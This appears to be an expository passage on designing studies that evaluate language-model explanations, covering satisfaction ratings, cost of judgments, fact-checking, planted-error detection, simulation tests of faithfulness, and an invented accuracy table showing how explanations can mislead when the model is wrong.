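Sometimes an explanation is meant to satisfy its reader. Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Better Software Explanations*, studied replies to complaints and questions about software. Six practitioners wrote replies, some by hand and some with a tool that used a language model to draft and improve the wording. Seventeen users judged 12 pairs each and were significantly more satisfied with the replies written with the tool.

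Satisfaction was sensible to measure here. A confusing or rude reply can annoy a customer even if it is correct. The practitioners, who were supposed to know the software, remained in charge of the content, so the evaluators didn't have to judge anything they weren't qualified to assess. But a customer can like a reply that doesn't solve their problem. A company could check for this by counting how many customers come back with the same question.

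Ratings and comparisons are also cheap enough to use as a first screen to reject explanations that are plainly nonsense. Chen and colleagues' test needs up to 30 judgments per explanation, with three people judging each of up to ten changed questions. If every judgment cost $0.12, the price of a comparison in the GPT-3 study, testing 250 explanations would cost up to $900, compared with $90 for three ordinary comparisons of each. The screen should be lenient, because researchers who keep only the explanations that evaluators like best may select for length and confidence before they have tested anything else.

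### What to add to a study

Researchers can have someone with expertise or access to sources verify each factual claim before the main evaluation. They can then report the win rate separately for pairs in which both explanations are true, so that a system can't raise that rate by stating falsehoods well. They can also use the fact-checks to count how often evaluators choose a false explanation over a true one.

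If checking every explanation isn't practical, researchers can insert known errors into some of them and count how many the evaluators catch. Suppose evaluators catch 60% of the planted errors and never object to a true explanation. If they flag 12% of the system's explanations as false, the real share is about 20%, because $0.12/0.6 = 0.2$. The planted errors need to be numerous and as subtle as the system's own. If evaluators catch 12 out of 20, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the real share of false explanations could be from 15% to 31%, before allowing for error in the 12%.

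The basic way to test faithfulness is to add a simulation test, in which one group predicts the model's answers after seeing the explanation and another predicts them without it. Using separate groups avoids mistaking the effect of seeing a question twice for a benefit of the explanation. The model must also have chosen its answers itself, which GPT-3 had not done in the job item. These studies need to be large. If people predict 61% of the model's answers correctly without an explanation, detecting a rise to 66% with 80% power takes about 1,450 independent predictions in each group. Hong and Roth had 700 per condition, which was too few to detect the two-point gain they observed.

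Usefulness requires a task that readers could get wrong. One group should see only the question, another should also see the model's answer, and a third should see the answer and the explanation. Without the second group, researchers may credit the explanation with a benefit that comes from the answer. They should also include questions that the model gets wrong and report those separately, as this invented example shows:

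| Readers' accuracy | Question only | With the model's answer | With the answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (80% of questions) | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Model wrong (20% of questions) | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| All questions | 62% | 72% | 73% |

Adding the explanation improves overall accuracy by one point. But on the questions the model gets wrong, readers who see the explanation are right only 25% of the time, half as often as readers who see only the question.
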